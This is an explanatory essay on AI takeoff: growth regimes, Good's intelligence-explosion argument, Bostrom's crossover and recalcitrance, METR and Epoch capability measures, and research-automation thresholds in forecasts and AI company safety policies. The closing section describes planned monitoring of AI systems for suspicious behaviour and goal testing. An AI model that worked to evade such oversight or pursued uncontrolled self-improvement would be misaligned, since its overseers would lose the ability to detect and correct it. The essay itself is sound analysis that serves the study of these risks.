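# Growth-rate changes in AI takeoff and the thresholds at which AI drives its own improvement

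## What does it mean for growth in AI to change regime?

*Takeoff* means the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI far beyond them. How fast it might go depends on a feedback loop in which research makes AI better and better AI can do more of the research. This loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists small cases that have already happened, such as AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI systems that help write the code for new ones. Ord applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. An *intelligence explosion* is the dramatic form of recursive self-improvement, an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less.

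Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on the pattern of growth. A *growth regime* is a period in which growth follows one pattern, such as a steady doubling time, and a regime change is a lasting shift to another pattern. A single startling new system or unusually good year is not a regime change.

### Level, rate and acceleration

People who argue about AI progress often slide between the level of capability (what systems can do now), the rate at which that level rises, and the change in that rate. Suppose there were a trustworthy score for general ability on which a typical person gets 100, the level that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the human baseline. Here are two invented families of AI systems over four years:

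| Year | Family A: score | Growth over the year | Family B: score | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 132 | 10% | 22 | 10% |
| 2 | 145 | 10% | 26 | 20% |
| 3 | 160 | 10% | 34 | 30% |
| 4 | 176 | 10% | 48 | 40% |

Family A is past the human baseline from the start, and nothing about its growth ever changes. Family B ends at less than half the human score, and its growth rate has quadrupled. So the news that an AI has overtaken people at something is news about the level, and it leaves the other two quantities open. The philosopher David Chalmers allows for a case like family B: as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out, self-improvement could in principle begin with a system far below human level, so long as that system could design a better one. (Chalmers adds that it isn't obvious any such system exists, people being the clearest example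 of a designer that might manage it.)

Growth can speed up in absolute terms while staying steady in percentage terms. Family A gains 12 points in its first year and 16 in its fourth, but its percentage growth rate is constant. Economists and most AI forecasters use percentages, or equivalently doubling times, so they count exponential growth as steady.

Doubling times also give the simplest definitions of the main growth patterns. Under linear growth, doubling times lengthen. A quantity that starts at 10 and gains 10 a year takes one year to double the first time, two years the second and four years the third. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling is shorter than the last, for example four years, then three, then two.

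A single equation covers all of these, and Ord starts from it:

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

In the equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, A is the level, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the general pace, and p sets how strongly the level feeds back into further growth. Growth is linear when p = 0, quadratic when p = ½, and exponential when p = 1. When p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and in this equation the curve heads for a vertical asymptote. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k·Aᵖ⁻¹, which rises with A only if p is greater than 1.

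That leaves two ways for growth to speed up. Something outside the equation can make k jump, after which growth is steady again at a faster pace. Or p can exceed 1, in which case growth speeds up continuously without needing a jump. Economists have described the history of the human economy in both ways.

### Economic history as jumps, or as one long acceleration

The economist Robin Hanson took the first view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted curves to estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, going back to two million BC. In the fit he prefers, history consists of three exponential modes. The economy doubled every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming, which was dominant from about 4900 BC, and every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

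The last figure doesn't match the world economy at the time, which was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson attributes this to the move from farming to industry being slow and still under way, and industry doesn't contribute the larger share in the fit until 2020. A simpler fit, which adds exponentials together, gives doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson finds hard to interpret. The two fits are almost equally good, but their doubling times for the industrial mode differ by a factor of more than two. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes Hanson's rounded figures of 250,000, 900 and 15 years.

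In Hanson's account, some part of an economy is nearly always growing much faster than the whole, and it nearly always slows down once the size of the whole begins to limit it. A new growth mode takes over in the very rare case where that part doesn't slow down and the whole economy ends up growing at its pace. Hanson tentatively suggests that science played this role for industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world product took around a century to double. With such different growth rates, a new regime can exist for a century while barely affecting aggregate figures. In a toy economy with those two doubling times, a fast sector that starts at a thousandth the size of the rest is still only about 5% of the total after a hundred years, and it overtakes the rest some 75 years later.

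Hanson also extrapolated that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, the economy would come to double every one to three weeks. Because this forecast relies on only three past jumps, one of which starts from the growth of animal brains, it is best taken as a sign of how large a regime change could be.

Another economist, Michael Kremer, modeled the same history without jumps. His model, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), has two main assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that technology limits how many people can live, so population grows in step with technology. Together, they make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so p equals 2 in the equation above.

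Kremer's population figures imply that doubling times shrank from roughly 95,000 years or more before 10,000 BC to about 1,900 years from then to AD 1, about 950 years from AD 1 to 1600, and 35 years in the 1960s. Over the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer's second test doesn't rely on the ancient growth rates. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people means more invention, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 the order of technological development did match the order of land area. With four regions, the probability of that match by chance is 1 in 24.

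A curve with p = 2 can't continue forever. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population in 1960. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a conclusion that Kremer presumes was a joke. Population growth instead peaked in the 1960s. Kremer's fuller model accounts for this because in it people have fewer children once their income passes a certain level. Better technology then stops producing more potential inventors, which breaks the feedback loop that had been accelerating population growth.

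In Hanson's history, p stays at 1 and k jumps twice, while in Kremer's, p is 2 and k stays constant. The data mostly can't decide between them because the early estimates are so sparse. For the foraging era, Hanson relies on estimates of ten thousand people at two million BC and half a million at around 750,000 BC, followed by figures that begin at 10,000 BC, where the standard estimate is four million. Going from ten thousand to four million takes between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years over two million years, and this calculation is almost the whole basis for the era's doubling time. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

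Kremer's series is no more reliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced its figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to, apparently, a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A commenter on the essay who favours continuous acceleration concedes that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would matter a great deal. With Kremer's numbers, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population of AD 1 was 1.5 times as large, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed.

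Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-running trend does. According to the reply, three separate exponentials should fit better than one smooth curve because they have more adjustable parameters, yet they still fit badly after 1500, where the data are good. Hanson's own comparison favored the exponential modes, with an average error of under 2% against 10% for the best simple hyperbola (a curve of Kremer's type), though the modes had eight adjustable parameters. We can safely infer only that a large and lasting rise in the growth rate has happened at least once. Population estimates for the Bronze Age are not enough to tell whether the rise was a jump or the steep part of a very old curve.

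### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea that AI could bring about another such rise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

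Every step of Good's argument except the last is close to true by definition. A machine may be able to design a better one, but the improvement could be small or the work could take a long time. The last step therefore needs another premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how this might fail, a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the first machine scores 100, the next three score 110, 115.5 and 118.4. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good's premise requires, but the scores never rise above 122.

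Suppose the proportionality thesis holds, and each generation of AI is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build. Capability then doubles roughly every seven years for as long as the process lasts. This is full recursive self-improvement, yet the growth rate stays constant. Growth accelerates only if the percentage improvement rises from one generation to the next, or if each generation takes less time to build.

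Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks an explosion likely, agrees that Good left this open. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the question as one of returns on reinvestment and compares it to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out, as AI progress would if each gain in ability led to a smaller one. If it is slightly above one, the reaction builds gradually, which Yudkowsky likens to ordinary economic growth. If it is far above one, the reaction explodes. The case for an explosion in AI is that an AI could do something very like reinvesting its discoveries in a bigger or faster brain, which human inventors have never been able to do. The case for progress dying out is that many problems in computer science require exponentially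 more computing for each equal step of improvement.

The length of each loop matters as much as the multiplication factor. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because its growth depended on a small fraction of neutrons that came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have been about a thousand times faster only because the loop was shorter.

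A chain reaction with a constant multiplication factor grows only exponentially. An "explosion" can be a jump to a much higher but steady growth rate, as in Hanson's history, or a growth rate that keeps rising, as in Kremer's. Hutter reserves "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time and uses "intelligence explosion" for any rapid rise far beyond human level. Good's argument leaves open which kind of growth would occur.

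### What the yardsticks measure

The table of two families assumed a trustworthy score for general ability, and no such score exists. Researchers use several substitutes.

The *time horizon* comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second multiple-choice questions to projects of many hours. The researchers paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and timed the successes. They then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself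 may need far less time than that, or more.

The result depends on measurement choices. Requiring 80% reliability makes the horizons about five times shorter. The choice of people used for comparison matters even more. On a set of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so the same AI would have a much longer horizon measured against contractors. The scale also has little room left to measure stronger models. METR (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed.

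The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A statistical model assigns each AI an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitted so that the gap between the two predicts the AI's result as well as possible. Researchers can then compare old and new AIs even if they never took the same test. The size of an ECI point is a convention, like the size of a degree of temperature.

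*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a task took 100 units of computing last year and takes 25 this year, efficiency has quadrupled. The measure has the advantage of natural units, since half the computing means twice the efficiency and nobody has to decide what a point on some scale is worth. But it holds performance fixed, so it doesn't measure whether AI can do new kinds of work. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing would make current designs good at every kind of intellectual work, particularly where there is no clear way to grade the answers.

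### Why acceleration depends on the yardstick

Suppose the best AI models gain a steady 14 points a year on the ECI. That is linear growth on the index, but one could equally define capability as the exponential of the index, and then the same models show exponential growth. Anyone who cares about the odds of success on a given benchmark has a reason to prefer the exponential version, because in a model of the kind Epoch AI uses, a fixed number of points multiplies those odds by a fixed factor.

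Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but exponentially on a more basic measure of strength. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of that measure, so the Elo trend doesn't prove that AI progress is merely linear, as people sometimes claim. Chalmers similarly saw that for nearly any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails.

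Changing the metric can also produce faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in every hundred hours of work, and its engineers eliminate two of the ten each year. The number of mistakes falls in a straight line, from 10 to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. But the average number of hours between mistakes rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and then infinity. Its growth rate climbs from 25% a year to 100% and then becomes infinite, even though the engineers removed the same number of mistakes each year. Ord thinks the time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of task in METR's collection, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or at having original ideas.

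A claim of acceleration is not arbitrary if it rests on a sudden break, because the break appears on any smooth rescaling of the index. If yearly gains double at a particular date, the line has a corner there. Rescaling may bend the line on either side, but it leaves the corner in place. The slope just after the corner is also still twice the slope just before, since rescaling stretches both by the same factor at that point. A gradual upward curve, however, can be straightened by choosing another scale. A break is also only guaranteed to appear on other scales for the *same* quantity. The time horizon and algorithmic efficiency measure different things, so one could break sharply while the other carried on as before.

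Another way to measure speed, which needs no scale, is to ask how long people working without AI would have taken to build the same system. If they would have taken ten years and the system arrived in one, progress was ten times as fast. The phrase "years of progress in months" is best understood in this sense. But nobody can observe how long those people would have taken, so someone has to estimate it, usually by extending an old trend on one of the measures above.

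## When does AI's own work become the main driver of its improvement?

People do most of the work of improving an AI at first, but a capable enough AI can take over some of it. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the word *crossover* for the point after which the AI's own work is the main source of its further improvement. Bostrom wanted to know how long takeoff would last, and reduced the question to one equation:

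rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by quality, so an hour from a brilliant engineer counts for more than an hour from a mediocre one. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If a team puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point takes 5 units, the system gains 20 points a year.

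Bostrom admits that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. *Superintelligence 6* (Katja Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists it as true by definition. So the equation alone can't show that AI will take off quickly. Whether it does depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as AI gets better.

### The marks on Bostrom's curve

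Bostrom plots the best AI's capability over time and marks three levels on the graph. The *human baseline* is the ability of a typical adult with the information sources and technology of a developed country. The *civilization baseline* is the combined ability of all humanity. Both baselines are fixed at their 2014 levels, so they don't rise if people later become smarter or better equipped. *Strong superintelligence* is a level vastly above the civilization baseline.

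Takeoff begins at the human baseline and ends at strong superintelligence. Bostrom calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He thinks a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

Crossover is also on the curve, somewhere above the human baseline, but its definition doesn't mention a level of ability. Bostrom divides the total effort into three parts: the AI's own work, the work of the project that is building it, and whatever the rest of the world contributes. Crossover comes when

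O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

An endnote adds that this may happen gradually, as the AI comes to outperform the outside researchers on more and more of the tasks involved in improving it.

### Why progress might speed up near human level

Recalcitrance can rise or fall. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human baseline. One is that a single missing insight may have held everything else back. Another is that an AI's general reasoning ability may improve for years without affecting its results, because its specialised tricks still work better. Once the general ability overtook them, performance would suddenly start to climb.

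His other reasons are about resources that are already available, which he calls overhangs. An AI that understood what it read about as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware.

Grace doubts that such easy gains would still be there. Grace argues that a project whose AI could read at enormous speed should have let it read most of the internet on the way to human level, and should already have bought any hardware that was cheap and useful. One reply is that a weaker AI might be unable to use these resources, but then the sudden gain in its ability to use them needs explaining. Grace's doubt about reading material has held up well. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public internet from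 the start, which uses up that overhang early. In any case, an overhang is a one-off gain that can't keep growth accelerating after the AI has used it.

Bostrom is more confident that effort will rise. He expects people to supply most of the increase at first, as a promising AI attracts money and researchers. After crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

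Grace looked at renewable energy for evidence of how human effort affects progress. Rich countries' funding for research in the field rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but Grace saw surprisingly little relationship between the funding curves and several measures of progress, some of which were almost straight lines. This was a quick look at one industry, chosen because the data were handy. Still, it's a reason not to treat spending as optimization power, since Bostrom's term includes the quality of the work.

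### Crossover depends on who contributes

A small example separates crossover from ability. Let I be an AI's intelligence on a scale where the human baseline is 100, and let each unit of effort add one point. People outside the AI contribute a fixed 10 points a year, and the AI contributes a tenth of its own intelligence:

yearly gain = 10 + 0.1 × I

The two contributions are equal when I = 100, so crossover falls at the human baseline, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the AI contributes 0.2 × I, crossover falls at I = 50, when the AI is half as intelligent as a typical person. If it contributes 0.01 × I, crossover doesn't come until I = 1,000.

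Both kinds of case are easy to imagine. An AI could be hopeless at most of what people do and very good at the particular engineering that improves it. On the other hand, a single AI as able as one engineer, in a project with a thousand engineers, would supply only about a thousandth of the effort. (Ten thousand copies of it would outnumber the engineers, so crossover also depends on how much hardware there is to run them.)

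Crossover also depends on outside effort. If people double their contribution from 10 to 20, progress speeds up and crossover moves from I = 100 to I = 200. The rush of money and talent that Bostrom expects would therefore raise the level of ability at which crossover happens, though it might also make crossover happen sooner. If nobody else is working on an AI, it passes crossover by definition as soon as it makes any improvement to itself, even if its ability is very low.

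This is why Grace calls the chapter's arguments "too qualitative". Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort will grow or where crossover lies, and without at least one of those numbers it's hard to see why AI should behave differently from other technologies that help their makers. In Grace's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too small to notice. Google would be near crossover only if improving all its products by 10% made its staff nearly 10% more productive.

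The best reply is that a search engine helps with a small part of the work, while an AI that can design experiments and write code could do nearly all of it. Bostrom also claims less than Grace's criticism might suggest, saying only that the feedback tends strongly to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been. But this doesn't supply the missing numbers. Grace reconstructs the chapter in ten steps and regards as most controversial the premise that either growth is already explosive before crossover or crossover is close to human level.

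### Crossing over without speeding up

Bostrom says that passing crossover fundamentally changes the dynamic, because any gain in the AI's ability then brings a proportional gain in the effort applied to improving it. But in the example where an AI with ability I gains 10 + 0.1 × I points a year, the percentage growth rate falls both before and after crossover. The AI gains 15 points a year (30%) at I = 50, 20 points (20%) at crossover, where I = 100, and 110 points (11%) at I = 1,000.

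The absolute gains keep rising, but the growth rate falls towards 10%, the rate from the AI's own work, because the outside contribution adds a smaller percentage as the AI gets stronger. Crossover does indicate how much the AI still depends on people. If everyone outside stopped work at I = 1,000, the yearly gain would fall only from 110 points to 100.

In this example, the growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls. The table below sets recalcitrance at 1 when I = 100. Each time I doubles, recalcitrance stays at 1 in one column, halves in another, and doubles in the last.

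| Intelligence (I) | Yearly gain, constant recalcitrance | Yearly gain, falling recalcitrance | Yearly gain, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 (30%) | 7.5 (15%) | 30 (60%) |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 200 | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 1,100 (110%) | 11 (1.1%) |

Crossover falls at I = 100 in every column, because recalcitrance divides the AI's effort and the outside effort alike, but growth after crossover differs greatly among the three. With constant recalcitrance, and treating growth as continuous, the three doublings after crossover take about 4.1, 5.1 and 5.9 years. With falling recalcitrance they take about 2.9, 1.8 and 1.1 years, and I goes to infinity just under seven years after crossover. Even in that case, the growth rate was already rising before I reached 100.

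In Bostrom's model, growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work of improving itself. Bostrom says the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios, but the equation also allows for decades. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

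In Bostrom's other case, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, and a constant outside effort alone would double the AI's capacity every 18 months. At crossover, the AI's own effort equals the outside effort. Total effort is then twice the outside effort, and the AI's capacity doubles again in only 7.5 months. It reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before 18 months after crossover, when the equation gives infinite capacity. Bostrom offers this as an illustration and expects physical limits to stop the growth before then.

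### Does recalcitrance fall or rise?

The 18-month doubling in this illustration roughly matches Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, combined with advances in software. Thorstad treats Moore's law as a warning, because research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by devoting far more labour and capital to research. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that these inputs had risen.

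Both can be right about the direction of recalcitrance, because it depends on the unit of progress. At a doubling every two years, computing capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Each doubling came to need eighteen times as much research, so recalcitrance rose if we count a doubling as one step. But the research needed for one extra unit of raw capacity fell by a factor of more than 100,000, so recalcitrance fell by that measure. Bostrom's feedback argument requires a scale on which an AI's contribution to research is proportional to its intelligence. Bostrom doesn't say what that scale is, and it may not be raw capacity, since a chip with a million times the capacity is not obviously a million times as good at research.

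In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, perhaps because a system makes the easy discoveries first. If it rises linearly with intelligence, as effort does, growth ends up linear, much as in the last column of the table. Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom overlooks this possibility. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns and says a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately increasing recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough.

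Benthall's more original argument is about prediction, which nearly every kind of intelligence needs. An AI working only on its own code can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. But it can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to get better evidence from the outside world. So self-improvement through algorithms alone must eventually stall.

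Critics in an online discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* replied that a limit on AI self-improvement isn't reassuring if it is far above human level. The relevant factor is how hard improvement is around and just above human ability, which Benthall doesn't measure. One critic added that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improvement, would have to rise at least linearly with intelligence throughout that range to prevent an intelligence explosion. Benthall concedes that the argument isn't decisive.

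In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) cites as evidence the history of AI, in which systems typically improved quickly at first and then ran into great difficulty. AI has advanced enormously since 2016, but the effort going into it has also grown enormously, so we can't infer how recalcitrance changed from the speed of progress alone.

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers how much recalcitrance would have to rise to prevent an explosion, assuming the AI does essentially all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Each case gives a different value of p in the growth equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, p is 0 and growth is linear. If it rises more slowly, p is between 0 and 1, so yearly gains get bigger but percentage growth slows. If recalcitrance is constant,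 p is 1, and if it falls, p is above 1.

So the critic's linear threshold is the right one for stopping the absolute gains from growing. It is too demanding if an explosion means a rising percentage growth rate, because under these assumptions recalcitrance prevents that if it stays constant or keeps rising, however slowly. People who expect acceleration therefore have more to prove. They could show that recalcitrance falls, or that effort grows faster than intelligence, for instance because a better AI also earns the money to run more copies of itself. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), similarly say that an explosion requires self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and economists have tried to measure which is faster.

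### One project or the whole field?

Bostrom imagines a single AI project that starts with a small share of the world's resources and becomes better at innovation than everyone else combined. Hanson questions how it could do so when the rest of the world is also trying as hard as it can to write better software. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, so there is no single place to improve it.

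Feedback doesn't solve this problem, because if better software makes it easier to write still better software, everyone who can buy it benefits. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the income from selling them. Hanson also suspects that the flat baselines in Bostrom's drawing mean that everyone else's tools have stopped improving. They are flat because Bostrom fixed them at 2014 levels, but if outside researchers' tools improve as fast as the AI does, their contribution also rises, and crossover may never come. For example, suppose the outside contribution is 10 + 0.15 × I while the AI still contributes 0.1 × I. Progress is then faster than before at every level of I, but the AI never contributes most of it.

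Hoffman's model shows why an AI project might not benefit from isolation. In the simplest version, an AI must buy its hardware but designs its own algorithms. It improves fastest by spending exactly half its effort earning money for hardware, so its progress depends on the wider economy. But Hoffman adds that if the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader could build up a substantial advantage.

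An ordinary head start could have the same effect if growth is steep enough. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to get from the human baseline to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches crossover. But this example assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader and that growth becomes explosive after crossover, which is the point in dispute.

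For anyone who cares about the speed of AI progress and not about which project wins, a better reply is that the feedback loop can run through the whole field. Hanson accepts that smarter machines may greatly increase the growth of the whole economy. Suppose ten equally good AIs each contribute 10 points of improvement a year, people contribute another 10, and everyone shares everything. Each AI then improves by 110 points a year, of which only 9% comes from its own work. None of the ten has reached crossover as Bostrom defines it, even though AI is doing 91% of the research.

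## Which thresholds do forecasters and AI companies use today?

Bostrom's crossover compares one AI with everyone outside it. Forecasters and AI companies now mostly use thresholds for a whole company's research, which count work done by any AI system. They fall into four kinds: ability (AI can do what a human researcher does), share of work (AI does most or all of the research), speed (research or AI progress runs at some multiple of its earlier speed), and self-sustaining acceleration (AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed).

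### What AI can do

The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) bases its takeoff model on milestones of ability. It divides the software side of AI research into two skills, coding and *research taste*. Coding lets a project carry out its experiments faster. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

An *Automated Coder* is an AI that can do all of a leading project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. The group's test is whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test is easier to meet than the definition. Suppose the engineers alone would produce 20 units of work a month, the AI alone 50, and the two together 100. The company would keep the AI over the engineers, but losing the engineers would still halve its output.

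A *Superhuman AI Researcher* also has research taste equal to that of the best human researcher, and it makes all human researchers in the project obsolete. This is full automation of AI research, at least for software. (The model leaves out research on chips and the making of them.)

AI Futures defines the milestones beyond this relative to gaps in human ability. A *superintelligence* is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition avoids a universal score but still requires a scale for measuring the gaps. If the best researcher is worth ten median ones, doubling the gap gives an AI worth 28 median researchers if we measure the gap as a difference, and 1,000 if we measure it on a logarithmic scale.

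Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" to name an ability threshold. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the term means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. This is much narrower than Ord's usage, which also covers AI that only helps with the work. The definition doesn't specify a speed. Anthropic expects that once AI reaches this threshold, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast the AI finds more efficient methods.

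*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, uses a third meaning. It calls self-improvement recursive only if the mechanism that produces the improvements also improves. Ord would count an AI that writes better training material for its successor every month, always by the same recipe, as recursive self-improvement. The survey's definition would exclude it because the AI is getting better at its tasks but no better at improving itself.

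### Who does the work, and whether it speeds up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as *automatable* when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Automatable research may not yet be automated, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the job long after AI was able to take it over. If an AI needs ten million dollars of computing to match a researcher who costs a million dollars a year, that researcher's work isn't automatable under this definition.

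For the share of work, one forecast uses a milestone of 99%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* follows the fraction f of research tasks that AI can do. In this model f approaches 100% without ever arriving, which the author, Thomas Kwa, chose as a deliberately cautious assumption. People work only on the tasks that remain. If AI does its part so fast that it never holds anything up, human labour goes further by a factor of

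1 / (1 − f)

Automation multiplies human labour by 2 when 50% of the work is automated, 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the multiplier tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90%. So "AI does nearly all of the research" is vague, because it covers a range in which the effect on labour can vary tenfold or more.

Cunningham and colleagues say that acceleration is self-sustaining when the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises with the level of efficiency, with outside inputs such as human labour and training compute held fixed. In the growth equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, where A is algorithmic efficiency, this means p is greater than 1.

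They calculate p by adding two effects. Better algorithms change how hard the next ones are to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises the absolute rate of improvement by 0.3% through the first effect and 0.5% through the second. Then p is 0.8, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research and the second figure rises to 0.8%, p is 1.1 and percentage growth speeds up. Later, p may fall below 1 again, for example because experiments run short of computing power.

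This threshold is harder to observe than the others. Companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so researchers have to estimate how progress would go if those inputs were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also define "intelligence explosion" more strictly than most people do, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Growth could accelerate for years and then level off without meeting that definition.

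### What the companies have promised

Leading AI companies have adopted thresholds for AI research in their safety policies, which set out what a company will do when its models become dangerous enough.

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it many times since. From March 2025 the policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The upper one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, achieving two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress meant roughly 1,000-fold growth.

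In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower level, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with a new version. Readers then pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant capabilities.

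Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that version's two ways to meet the threshold. One is a single model that can replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a comparable price. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace.

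The second route has three further conditions. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

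Once Anthropic meets the threshold by either route, it plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, systematically test whether its models are pursuing the goals it intends, and produce risk reports that outsiders review. Zinner notes that the policy separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic reserves the right to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it.

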